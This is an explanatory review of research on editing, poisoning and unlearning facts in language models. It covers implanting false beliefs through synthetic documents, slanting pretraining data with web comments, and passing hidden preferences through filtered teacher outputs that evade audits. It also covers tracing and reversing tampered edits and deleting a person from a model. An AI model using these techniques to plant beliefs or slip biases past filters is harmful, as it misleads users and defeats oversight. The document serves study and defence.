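Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, argue for planning an edit's desired changes and the protection of other facts together. They first tested five existing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also turned 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, which is supposed to protect existing knowledge, damaged 71.2% of them. These facts were damaged more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key or tightly clustered together.

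Their method, joint neighbourhood optimisation (JNO), starts by listing related facts. If an edit changes the US president from Biden to Trump, the First Lady should change too, while the capital and the currency should not. The method then searches for values for all the facts that should change, by minimising:

Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

As in ROME, kᵢ is the key of fact i, vᵢ is the planned value and W is the matrix to edit. The three parts have different purposes:

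- The probability term makes each value produce the intended answer oᵢ.
- The α term penalises large changes to the layer's output. The penalty increases with dᵢ, the highest similarity between this fact's key and the key of any protected fact.
- The β term penalises differences between the values of two facts whose keys are close together, because sᵢⱼ = 1 / (‖kᵢ − kⱼ‖² + a small constant).

If two facts about Castellow have identical keys, sᵢⱼ becomes very large and their values must be almost the same. MEMIT-Merge makes the values match directly by searching for one value per person.

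Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned values would produce the intended answers, and it rejects the edit if too many fail. The researchers tested it on 839 edits from RippleEdits, applied in sequence. The other methods also received the related facts, so JNO had no extra information. The table gives the percentages for Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | AlphaEdit | Best of nine earlier methods | JNO |
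|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the edit itself | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.2 |
| Logical generalization | 60.5 | 63.1 | 72.1 |
| Compositionality, both kinds | 43.2 | 49.3 | 58.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 62.6 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 55.7 | 58.7 | 72.4 |
| Preservation | 41.4 | 49.7 | 63.8 |

JNO rejected 3.7% of the edits, which explains some of its lower success rate. When the researchers made it carry out every edit, its relation specificity was still 66.5%, but its aliasing score dropped to 67.7%, slightly below that of the best earlier method.

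The aliasing scores are much lower than those Cohen and colleagues found. Across three models, the earlier methods scored 53–69%, although they nearly always changed the answer for the original name. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Cohen's team tested successful edits and excluded questions the model couldn't answer beforehand. Still, the scores suggest that after hundreds of edits, a model may often give the corrected answer for one name but not for another name for the same person or thing.

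JNO also depends on its list of related facts. When the researchers replaced 30% of these with facts from other edits, relation specificity fell from 72.4% to 63.9%. General rules can generate such a list for a president, but a developer correcting an obscure volcanologist's record would need other reliable facts about her. Huang and colleagues point out that no finite list can guarantee the right result for facts that aren't on it.

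### Damage far from the edited fact

Nishi and colleagues studied these more distant effects in a small artificial world where they could check the facts systematically. They created 2,048 entities, identified only by numbers, and arranged them in a ring in three different random orders. For each order, the facts specify which entity is one, two, three or four places from each entity in either direction. This makes eight relations per order and 24 in total.

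A two-layer transformer learned the seating from 100 million short sequences of entities and relations. It recalled 94–99% of the facts it had seen, depending on the order, and did equally well on facts it had to infer by reversing a relation. For example, if one guest sits to another's left, the second sits to the first one's right. It also correctly answered 79–94% of questions that combined two relations in a new way. Its internal vectors for the entities formed rings, which suggests it had learned the overall arrangement instead of memorising separate pairs.

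The researchers then edited one fact at a time. Some edits corrected facts the model had learned wrongly, and others introduced false facts, in which the new neighbour sat one to four places from the true one. The table shows the average change in recall, in percentage points, for orders that the editing method neither edited nor tried to protect. Before the edits, recall averaged about 97%.

| Method | Correction | False, 1 place away | 2 places | 3 places | 4 places |
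|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

After ROME inserted a single false fact four places from the truth, the model recalled only about 19% of the seating on an unrelated evening. Even correcting a real mistake made the model worse overall.

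To find out why, the researchers measured how much the edit changed the distances between the entities' vectors:

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

D is a table of the distances between every pair of entities before the edit, and D* is the same table afterwards. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is 0 if no distance changes. Some distortion is unavoidable, because even a neat swap of two entities counts as distortion.

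With ROME, the average distortion in the edited order was 1.8 when the false neighbour was one place away, and rose to 21.9, 26.2 and 27.9 at successively greater distances. The researchers call this *representation shattering* because the ring broke up in plots of the vectors. Among corrections, distortion statistically accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss.

This is strong evidence that the distortion and the errors are connected, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other. A more distant false neighbour also contradicts the model's other facts more severely, which could itself cause errors. The pattern was also less regular for the other methods. MEMIT's distortion was 1.9, 8.6, 9.3 and 8.8 at the four distances, levelling off while accuracy continued to fall.

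The researchers looked for the same effect in larger models trained on ordinary text. Llama 3 8B arranges the months in a ring. The researchers used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", moving each answer one, two or three months earlier. The larger the shift, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. Mamba 2.8B, which is not a transformer, showed the same distortion, but the researchers couldn't run the reasoning test on it because it wasn't trained to follow instructions.

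They also used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed each of 25 European cities in the wrong country. Moving a city to the country farthest from its original one in the model's internal space caused about 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest.

The collapse in the artificial world probably exaggerates the danger to real people. Its model represented 2,048 entities with vectors of only 24 numbers, while Llama 3 8B's vectors have 4,096, so the entities had much less room to stay separate. Each entity's position also determined its relations to 24 others, whereas Castellow's birthplace determines almost nothing about anyone else. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a single ROME edit to GPT-J lowered accuracy on other subjects by only about three percentage points.

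The study is better evidence that an edit can disturb entities with no logical connection to the subject, and that large changes to a model's existing knowledge do more harm than small ones. By this reasoning, changing Castellow's birthplace from Bradford to Whitby should be safer than changing it to Jakarta. But the researchers tested no edits to people, and in the closest experiment, which used cities, the distance made only a modest difference.

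## How training text shifts everything a model associates with a person

A knowledge edit starts from a chosen question and the answer the model should give, but ordinary training text has no such target. Suppose several thousand web pages mention the volcanologist Marit Castellow in sentences like "Castellow, whose methods have their critics, dates the eruption to spring" or "The museum thanked Castellow and asked a second expert to check the figures". Most scientists have critics, and museums often ask for second opinions, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Training on these pages could still make the model portray her less favorably.

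A reputation of this kind consists of many small changes in what the model associates with a person. Whatever the question, words like "disputed" become slightly more likely after the person's name and words like "authoritative" slightly less likely, even if none of the model's answers is false.

### Many small pushes in one direction

In training, a model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual token more likely. If gᵢ is the gradient of the prediction error on document i and η is a small step size, the total change after n documents is roughly:

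change in weights ≈ −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Part of each document's push is peculiar to that document, and part is common to all of them. Suppose the peculiar part has a size of 1 and a random direction, while the common part, a faint doubt about Castellow, has a size of only 0.1. Random pushes mostly cancel, so after 10,000 documents the peculiar parts add up to about 100. The common parts add up to 1,000. (This is a simplification, because the gradients change as the weights do.)

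A ROME edit changes one matrix and is keyed to the person's name. Training can change many layers at once, and its effects can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention the person. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller set of texts. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their internal vectors at the first five tokens. When they added this difference to a fine-tuned model's internal vectors as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning documents. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with text resembling a cookery manual.

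The researchers attribute this trace to whatever all the fine-tuning documents had in common, which fits the sum above. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well.

One direct question shows whether an edit has worked, but a change in reputation is easier to see across many answers, especially those that require judgment, such as references, summaries and comparisons.

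### Prompting, editing and training compared

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving a model a false fact. The study tested 24 of these facts, usually by giving them to Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were technical errors that a careful reader might catch, and a few "egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

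- For *prompting*, a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one.
- For *mechanistic editing*, they split a description of the false fact and its background into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit.
- For *synthetic-document fine-tuning*, a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers then trained the model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

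They call the result a "belief" to the extent that the model treats the false fact like one it learned in ordinary training. They measured the depth of a belief in three ways.

The *generality* tests checked whether the model used the false fact when it wasn't asked about it directly. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked for smart-oven software, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted and fine-tuned models generally used the false temperature in such tasks, while edited models mostly didn't.

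To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it. Fine-tuned models mostly kept it unless it was egregious, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B switched between the false and true versions partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

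The third measure was *internal similarity* to true beliefs. The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to tell true statements from false ones. A standard probe classified most facts implanted by prompting or fine-tuning as true, and the real facts they replaced as false. This test can't be demanding, because prompted facts that the model gave up when challenged also passed it. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, caught most of the falsehoods. It failed on the most plausible fine-tuned facts: all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

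Synthetic documents therefore implanted beliefs most deeply, but they were weakest at implanting implausible facts. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a fine-tuned model might be playing a role, or might hold the belief only in some contexts, and that finding out is as hard as establishing what any other model believes. Slocum and colleagues partly addressed this doubt by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a fact was true. It did well on simple questions but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned models did not show this drop.

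The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for short facts with a clear subject and object. The model couldn't connect the separate claims into one story when given too little context, but with too much, the key at the end of the subject's name also encoded the surrounding words. Writing many more versions of each claim didn't reliably help.

### Why varied documents work

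When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of one description instead of 40,000 varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the tests of generality. A false claim about Castellow that appears in obituaries, course notes and forum threads may therefore affect a model more broadly than one press release copied thousands of times. A direct question about the claim might not show the difference.

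The size of the weight change seems to matter less. When the researchers restricted their updates to rank one, the mathematical form of a ROME edit, the updates worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten.

The researchers put a notice at the top of each document declaring it false, and in another version also listed which parts were false. The notices weakened the model's belief in egregious facts but hardly affected its belief in the others, even though the model, when asked, could tell from the notice that a document was false. A page that repeats a rumour about Castellow under the heading "false" might still strengthen a model's belief in the rumour. This is an extrapolation, because the documents in the study went on to present the claim as true, whereas a real debunking argues against it throughout.

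Training only on the synthetic documents also made models bring up the implanted topic where it didn't belong. One model that had learned false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for motor neurone disease, mentioned the drug in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document reduced this but did not eliminate it. If the same happened with a person, a model could bring up Castellow's supposed misconduct when asked a general question about volcanoes.

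### When the false fact is in the prompt

When a prompt contains a false statement, an ordinary model often answers as if it were true, but tends to mention where the statement came from. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about, and then tested the model on facts absent from the training data.

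The *belief rate* is the share of answers that use the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Much of this rise came from the model no longer citing the prompt, which the original model nearly always did when it used the fact. On questions about a fact's consequences, and on estimates that depended on it indirectly, the trained model came close to models fine-tuned on the individual fact, except for events after its original training data ended. When users pushed back, it backed down more often.

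The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. These words appeared no more often for false facts in the marked part of the prompt than for true ones. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the belief rate on some tests. Sutradhar and Roger caution that rewarding a model on a measure of belief makes that measure less trustworthy.

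Attribution also matters when an assistant uses retrieved web pages. If it writes "according to a newspaper report, Castellow was convicted of fraud", the reader can look up the report and discover that it concerns an accountant with the same name. If the assistant states the conviction without mentioning the report, the reader doesn't have that lead to follow.

They also asked models whether entities were real or fictional, using 24 real entities and sets of famous and newly invented fictional ones. Models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact became worse at telling these apart, although they did about as well as before on standard tests of ability. The model trained on many facts in prompts could still mostly tell them apart. Fine-tuning on documents about one falsehood can therefore make a model worse at judging whether entities those documents never mention are real.

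### The same events, written differently

The synthetic documents all asserted something false, so *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about tone and framing. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese-language documents: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or random web text. They then asked the resulting models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared the answers with those of the original model.

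After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the further-trained model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. The researchers matched the state-controlled news to the scripted articles by topic and date, so the scripted articles' extra effect probably came more from how they presented events than from which events they covered. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country.

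Such text is already common in training data. The researchers found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open dataset shared long passages with state-coordinated news. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so most of the text had spread beyond its original source.

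When a model describes a person with unexpected hostility, it might really be describing somebody else, so a study of how favourably models portray people needs to check for mistaken identity. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. They first compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary, partly to rule out confusion with another person. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive its own description was on a five-point scale. The ratings differed with the language of the question and the region where the developer was based. The study can't show how much of this came from training text, since developers also shape their models' answers in other ways. It also doesn't assume that any model is neutral, so its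 scores only show how favourably models portray someone relative to each other.

### Web comments and a preference between companies

Most training text comes from the open web, where many pages let strangers add comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely such a comment is to end up in the data for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a model's training. They multiplied three probabilities:

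0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first is the share of about 182,000 sampled web pages on which the researchers detected comments. The second is the probability that a comment on such a page survives when software extracts the plain text. The third is the probability that the page then passes the filters for format, language and quality. The estimate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents (0.067%) in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters the researchers used.

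The researchers simulated the comments in saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real websites. Some sites may block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal, and commercial developers may filter their data more or less strictly.

To test whether such text affects the models trained on it, the researchers pretrained small models from scratch. A tiny fraction of the training text favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Many of the statements were opinions, such as that one carmaker is the better choice for rough roads. For each pair, the researchers took 20 new statements and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to each one with the favoured company's name or with the two names swapped. The table shows how far the preference moved, in percentage points, when the slanted text made up 0.1%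 of the training tokens. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share of effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

*Instruction tuning* trains a model on example conversations so that it behaves like an assistant. Ordinary instruction tuning, using conversations that contained none of the slanted text, removed most of the preference, and removed more of it in the larger models. This is reassuring, but the largest model tested is tiny by current standards. The experiment also doesn't show whether the preference was removed from the weights or only stopped affecting answers in a chat format.

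Even smaller amounts of slanted text had a surprisingly large effect. At 0.001% of tokens, a hundredth of the amount in the table, the preference in the 1.3-billion-parameter model still moved by 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after instruction tuning. In the smallest model, the same share moved it by only 3.0 points after pretraining. Larger models aren't necessarily more susceptible, because they also trained on proportionally more text, and the largest trained on about twenty times as much slanted material as the smallest.

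### Favour without any mention

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. To remove every detectable reference to the target, they discarded any answer that mentioned it or seemed to favour it. They then fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers, which typically gave a temperature conversion or defined a technical term.

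They then asked the fine-tuned models 50 variants of a question about their favourite leader, country or religion. Models trained on similar answers from a teacher without the instruction almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after further attempts to clean the data. For the first column, the researchers removed a random 10% of the answers as a comparison. For the second, they told another model exactly what they had done and had it remove suspicious answers. For the third, they had another model reword every answer.

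| Target | Random removal | Informed filtering | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

It is still unclear why this works. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar links between styles of wording and particular entities during pretraining. Some of the answers that the informed filter removed hint at what such links might look like. For instance, a list of easily forgotten party supplies included "bin liners", a British term that expresses no opinion about Britain, and the rewording changed it to "trash bags". But the filter caught only 1–6% of the answers, and the effect survived without them, so whatever carried it must have been spread through the others.

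In most of these experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the proportion of biased examples, not their number, so an accidental effect of this size is less likely in a large mixed dataset. The researchers also tested 30 public figures, from scientists to world leaders. The fine-tuned models favored many of them more, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict which ones, or by how much.

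Audit results depended heavily on the questions asked. With direct questions about a model's preferences, an automated judge flagged a pro-Reagan model every time and a clean model 30% of the time. A general-purpose auditing tool, which probed for misbehaviour through longer conversations, hardly distinguished the two models.

### What is unknown about private people

These studies concern companies, countries, a religion, public figures, and invented or false facts. None measured how training text changes a model's disposition towards a private individual, and there are reasons to think private individuals could be either more or less vulnerable to such changes.

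A model has learned little about a private person that would contradict a new claim. Slocum and colleagues found that models learned false facts more easily the more plausible those facts were given the models' prior knowledge, and few claims about a stranger are implausible. A handful of hostile pages could also make up most of the training text about that person.

However, the experiments used far more text than exists about most people. In Slocum and colleagues' work, models typically adopted false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 520,000 tokens of slanted text even at the smallest share they tested. If Castellow appears in a few dozen conference reports, the total might be 20,000 tokens. Nobody knows whether that is enough for a model to form any consistent impression of her, or whether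 it would mostly treat her as a generic scientist. And if Draganov and colleagues are right that their effect depends on associations from pretraining, text that never mentions Castellow would have little effect on how the model represents her, because it would have few associations with her.

Shared names add a problem that these studies didn't test. "Boeing" and "Ronald Reagan" nearly always refer to one company and one man, but more than one person is named Marit Castellow, so articles about the accountant's trial could change what a model associates with all of them. The volcanologist's reputation might then suffer even if the model never attributed the conviction to her.

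Testers could adapt the name-swapping test that Graf and colleagues used for companies to study a private person. They could give a model the same job application many times, sometimes under Castellow's name and sometimes under invented ones, and compare its recommendations. Names also suggest age, class and ethnicity, so a fair comparison would need many invented names similar to hers.

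## Whether a corrupted identity is harder to repair than a wrong fact

The number of wrong answers is a poor guide to how hard a model is to repair, because one change inside a model can alter many answers at once. Model B is therefore not necessarily harder to repair than Model A, even though it needs at least six corrected answers about Marit Castellow where Model A needs one, and nobody knows how many other questions Model B would get wrong. The most relevant evidence comes from research on undoing edits and on deleting a whole person from a model. Undoing an edit often succeeds, but deleting a person is much messier.

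### Undoing an edit

The easiest errors to repair are those introduced by editing the weights. A developer who kept the original weights can restore them. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, in which someone has only the edited model and doesn't know which fact the edit changed. This could happen to anyone who downloads a model that a stranger has tampered with.

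A ROME edit leaves a trace because it adds a *rank-one* matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row, and this addition must be large enough to override the old answer. A technique called *singular value decomposition* splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, from largest to smallest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

W′ is the edited matrix, each σ is the size of a term, and each u and v is a vector of length 1. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the largest term pointed in almost the same direction as the rows of the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread across several of the largest terms.

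The repair deletes the first few terms. The researchers tried this on 310 edits and checked whether the model's next token matched that of the unedited model. The table shows the best results from deleting up to 15 terms.

| Model | Terms deleted | Original answer returned | Inserted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
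| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the inserted answer was easier than recovering the original one. For example, GPT-2 XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, and an edit changed its answer to Venezuela. After the repair, the model placed the highway in Mexico. The repair did little harm otherwise, at least in Llama 3, where the repaired models did about as well as the edited ones on six standard language tests.

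Other editing methods leave a fainter trace. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change, so the edit doesn't stand out among the largest terms. The researchers had to delete 2,162 terms to recover 64% of the original answers in Llama 3. MEMIT spreads each edit over five matrices. After a single MEMIT edit, the best recovery rate was 55% for a Qwen model and 75% for a Mistral model. After a batch of 1,000 edits, the rates were 47% and 67%.

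Youssef and colleagues also trained models to recover the inserted answer from an edited matrix without being given the question. This worked for 91–99% of ROME edits but fewer than 3% of AlphaEdit edits.

Reversing an edit restores the model's earlier answer, whether or not it was true. If Model A learned "Scarborough" from web pages, there is no edit to reverse. If a developer had already corrected the answer to "Whitby", reversing that edit would bring "Scarborough" back.

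### Undoing some edits and keeping others

A model may contain both malicious edits and useful corrections. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits to a model and then tried to undo either one or 50 of them. Users of their method must specify which edits to undo, but they don't need the original weights or a list of the edits to keep.

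The method shrinks individual numbers within the u and v vectors of the largest terms instead of deleting those terms entirely. It learns a factor between 0 and 1 for each number, so that the model's answers to the chosen questions approach those of a version with the largest terms deleted. It also penalises changes at any token except the last one of the subject's name. The table shows how often the model's next token was the intended one after the researchers undid 50 edits from the CounterFact benchmark. The intended token is the original model's for undone edits and the edited model's for kept edits.

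| Editing method | GPT-2 XL, undone | GPT-2 XL, kept | Llama 3 8B, undone | Llama 3 8B, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96% | 74% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| AlphaEdit | 84% | 84% | 50% | 57% |

In Llama 3, edits that ROME made to one layer were easier to separate than edits that MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread over several layers. Undoing a single edit usually disturbed the others less than undoing 50 did.

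A simpler approach is to edit the chosen facts back. On CounterFact, this preserved the other edits better than the new method did, but on another dataset, ZsRE, it was often worse. GPT-2 XL with ROME edits still gave the edited answer for 47% of the kept edits, compared with 77% under the new method. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repeated subjects were part of the problem, which fits the earlier finding that edits to facts about the same person interfere with each other.

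ROME's formula implies something odd about several edits to one person. Each edit adds a matrix of the form L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the key for the person's name. If two edits to Castellow use the same key, together they add:

L₁(C⁻¹k)ᵀ + L₂(C⁻¹k)ᵀ = (L₁ + L₂)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The sum is still a rank-one matrix. If a vandal used six ROME edits to give the volcanologist the accountant's biography, the edits would combine into a single change to the weights, and deleting that change should undo all six. Keeping one of the six would be much harder, because it would require separating L₁ from the rest of the sum. Neither team tested this, but in theory an identity error made this way would be about as easy to reverse as a single false fact.

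### Deleting a whole person

*Entity-level unlearning* tries to remove all the information a model holds about an entity, not just selected facts. It is the closest measured case to changing a model's whole representation of a person, but it isn't a repair, because if it succeeds, the model no longer recognises the person, which is itself an identity error.

Most methods train the model on a *forget set*, a list of questions and answers about the person. The simplest, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training to make the listed answers less likely. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is also meant to suppress these answers, but it is less likely to wreck the model. Developers often add a *retain set* of questions whose answers should stay the same.

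The first difficulty is assembling the forget set, the data a model is meant to unlearn, because nobody can list everything a model has learned about a real person. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions each. They trained Llama 2 7B on all the answers, so they had a complete list for every author. They then compared unlearning using the complete list with unlearning using 20 questions that the model generated when prompted with the author's name.

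A version of NPO lowered the average probability of the right answers from 0.99 to 0.03 with the complete list, but only to 0.51 with the model's own list. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 65.5% to 22.5% with the complete list, but only to 43% with the model's own. Longer lists helped less and less. The model's list scored 0.31 for coverage of the complete list with 20 questions and 0.41 with 40. Reaching 40 took about 36 rounds of prompting, compared with six or seven for 20.

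These results may even understate how hard unlearning is. TOFU uses fine-tuning to teach models about its fictitious authors, and Ma and colleagues found that knowledge from fine-tuning was more fragile than knowledge from pretraining.

Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, used real people and a much longer list of questions. They took 20 targets from Wikipedia's most popular pages and had GPT-4o write 15,651 questions about them, nearly 800 each. For the retain set, they added 90,954 questions about 144 other people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the targets' pages. Without a retain set, four standard unlearning methods reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on what it should have remembered from 51.2 to between 0 and 3.5. A retain set prevented this collapse, and questions about closely related people protected the model better than general ones alone.

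Choi and colleagues' own method also penalises moving the weights far from their starting values. It raised the forgetting score from 45.5 to 87.8, but the remembering score fell to 46.6. They report that the model could still produce gibberish after unlearning.

### Shorter lists and what survives

Two methods from 2026 need much less material. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) introduces *consistency-aware editing*, which needs only about 70 prompts per person. The method turns facts from Wikidata into prompts, paraphrases them, and selects those whose keys best cover what the model associates with the name. Like MEMIT, it then searches for changes at the last token of the name, but every change should make the model give an answer like "unknown". It also penalises differences between these changes, so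 that they don't pull the person's vector in conflicting directions.

The researchers tested it on RWKU, a benchmark of famous people. They deleted 100 people from Llama 3 8B one at a time, starting from the original model each time. The scores measure how much of the reference answers the model reproduced. "Neighbours" are closely related facts that the model should keep.

| Method | Facts about the person | Neighbours |
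|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Prompt only, weights unchanged | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 |

The methods that removed more about the person generally did more damage to the neighbours. In a separate test on ten people, consistency-aware editing lowered the score for neighbours from 87.6 to 53.5.

How much survived the edit depended on the type of question. After consistency-aware editing, the score was 9% on simple questions but about 30% on *reverse queries*, which give a fact and ask for the person. It was 28% when the prompt began with text designed to elicit an answer, and 23% when the question was in another language. Multiple-choice questions also scored 30%, though some of that may be guesswork. Reverse queries probably still work because the edit acts at the person's name, and a question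 such as "Which volcanologist wrote a history of Etna?" doesn't contain it.

In *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user supplies only a name or a short description, and the model generates the forget set. The system asks the model about the person ten times and keeps the names, titles and places that appear in at least 20% of the answers. It repeats this for each item it keeps, building a graph of what the model associates with the person. It then turns links in the graph into questions whose answer is the person's name, and writes a second set of questions about the person's neighbours in the graph.

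The graph covers more than direct questioning does, but when the researchers compared it with the known profile of a TOFU author, it had missed the author's gender and the parents' occupations. In Llama 2 7B, NPO lowered the score for facts about eight famous people from 0.68 to 0.33, but it also lowered the score for neighbours from 0.69 to 0.40 and accuracy on a general trivia test from 41% to 17%. Gradient ascent lowered the neighbours' score less, to 0.64, but it also removed less about the famous people, whose score fell only to 0.54.

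The generated questions did not have to be factually correct. Li and colleagues varied the share of correct items in the forget set from 0% to 100%, and unlearning with gradient ascent worked about equally well throughout. A developer may not need to know which of a model's associations with Castellow are true in order to suppress them, but would need to know in order to repair them.

### Removing knowledge or hiding it

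A model may stop giving an answer without having lost the information. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, one method trained the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about an author. The overlap between its replies and the right answers fell from 98% to 1.5%, but mostly because the model had learned to refuse. It still gave the right answers an average probability of 0.35 and answered 51.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 65.5% before.

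Other methods hide the truth behind falsehoods. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, define unlearning by the model's uncertainty. After a fact has gone, the model should be as uncertain about the answer as if it had never seen the fact in training. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*:

H = −Σ p ln p

In this formula, p is the probability of each possible answer. If a model gives three birthplaces probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.11. If all three are equally likely, it is 1.10. Adding a false birthplace may move probability from the true answer to the false one without making the model much less certain, and the model may still link the person to the true answer.

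One method they tested, WHP+, trains a model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. This is deliberate conflation, in the sense used for Castellow. Afterwards, the model gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, a historian from Renaissance Florence. It also described Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian, as a former Chancellor of Germany and placed his birthplace, the village of Rantzau, in the state of New York.

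Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model on 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person until it assigns every option the same probability. It also trains the model to keep its original answers to questions about 100 other celebrities. Llama 3.1 8B then declined to answer 93% of open questions about the deleted people, typically replying that it could not find any information. But equal probabilities may go beyond the definition, because a model never trained on text about Benedetto Varchi could still guess from his name that he was born in Italy.

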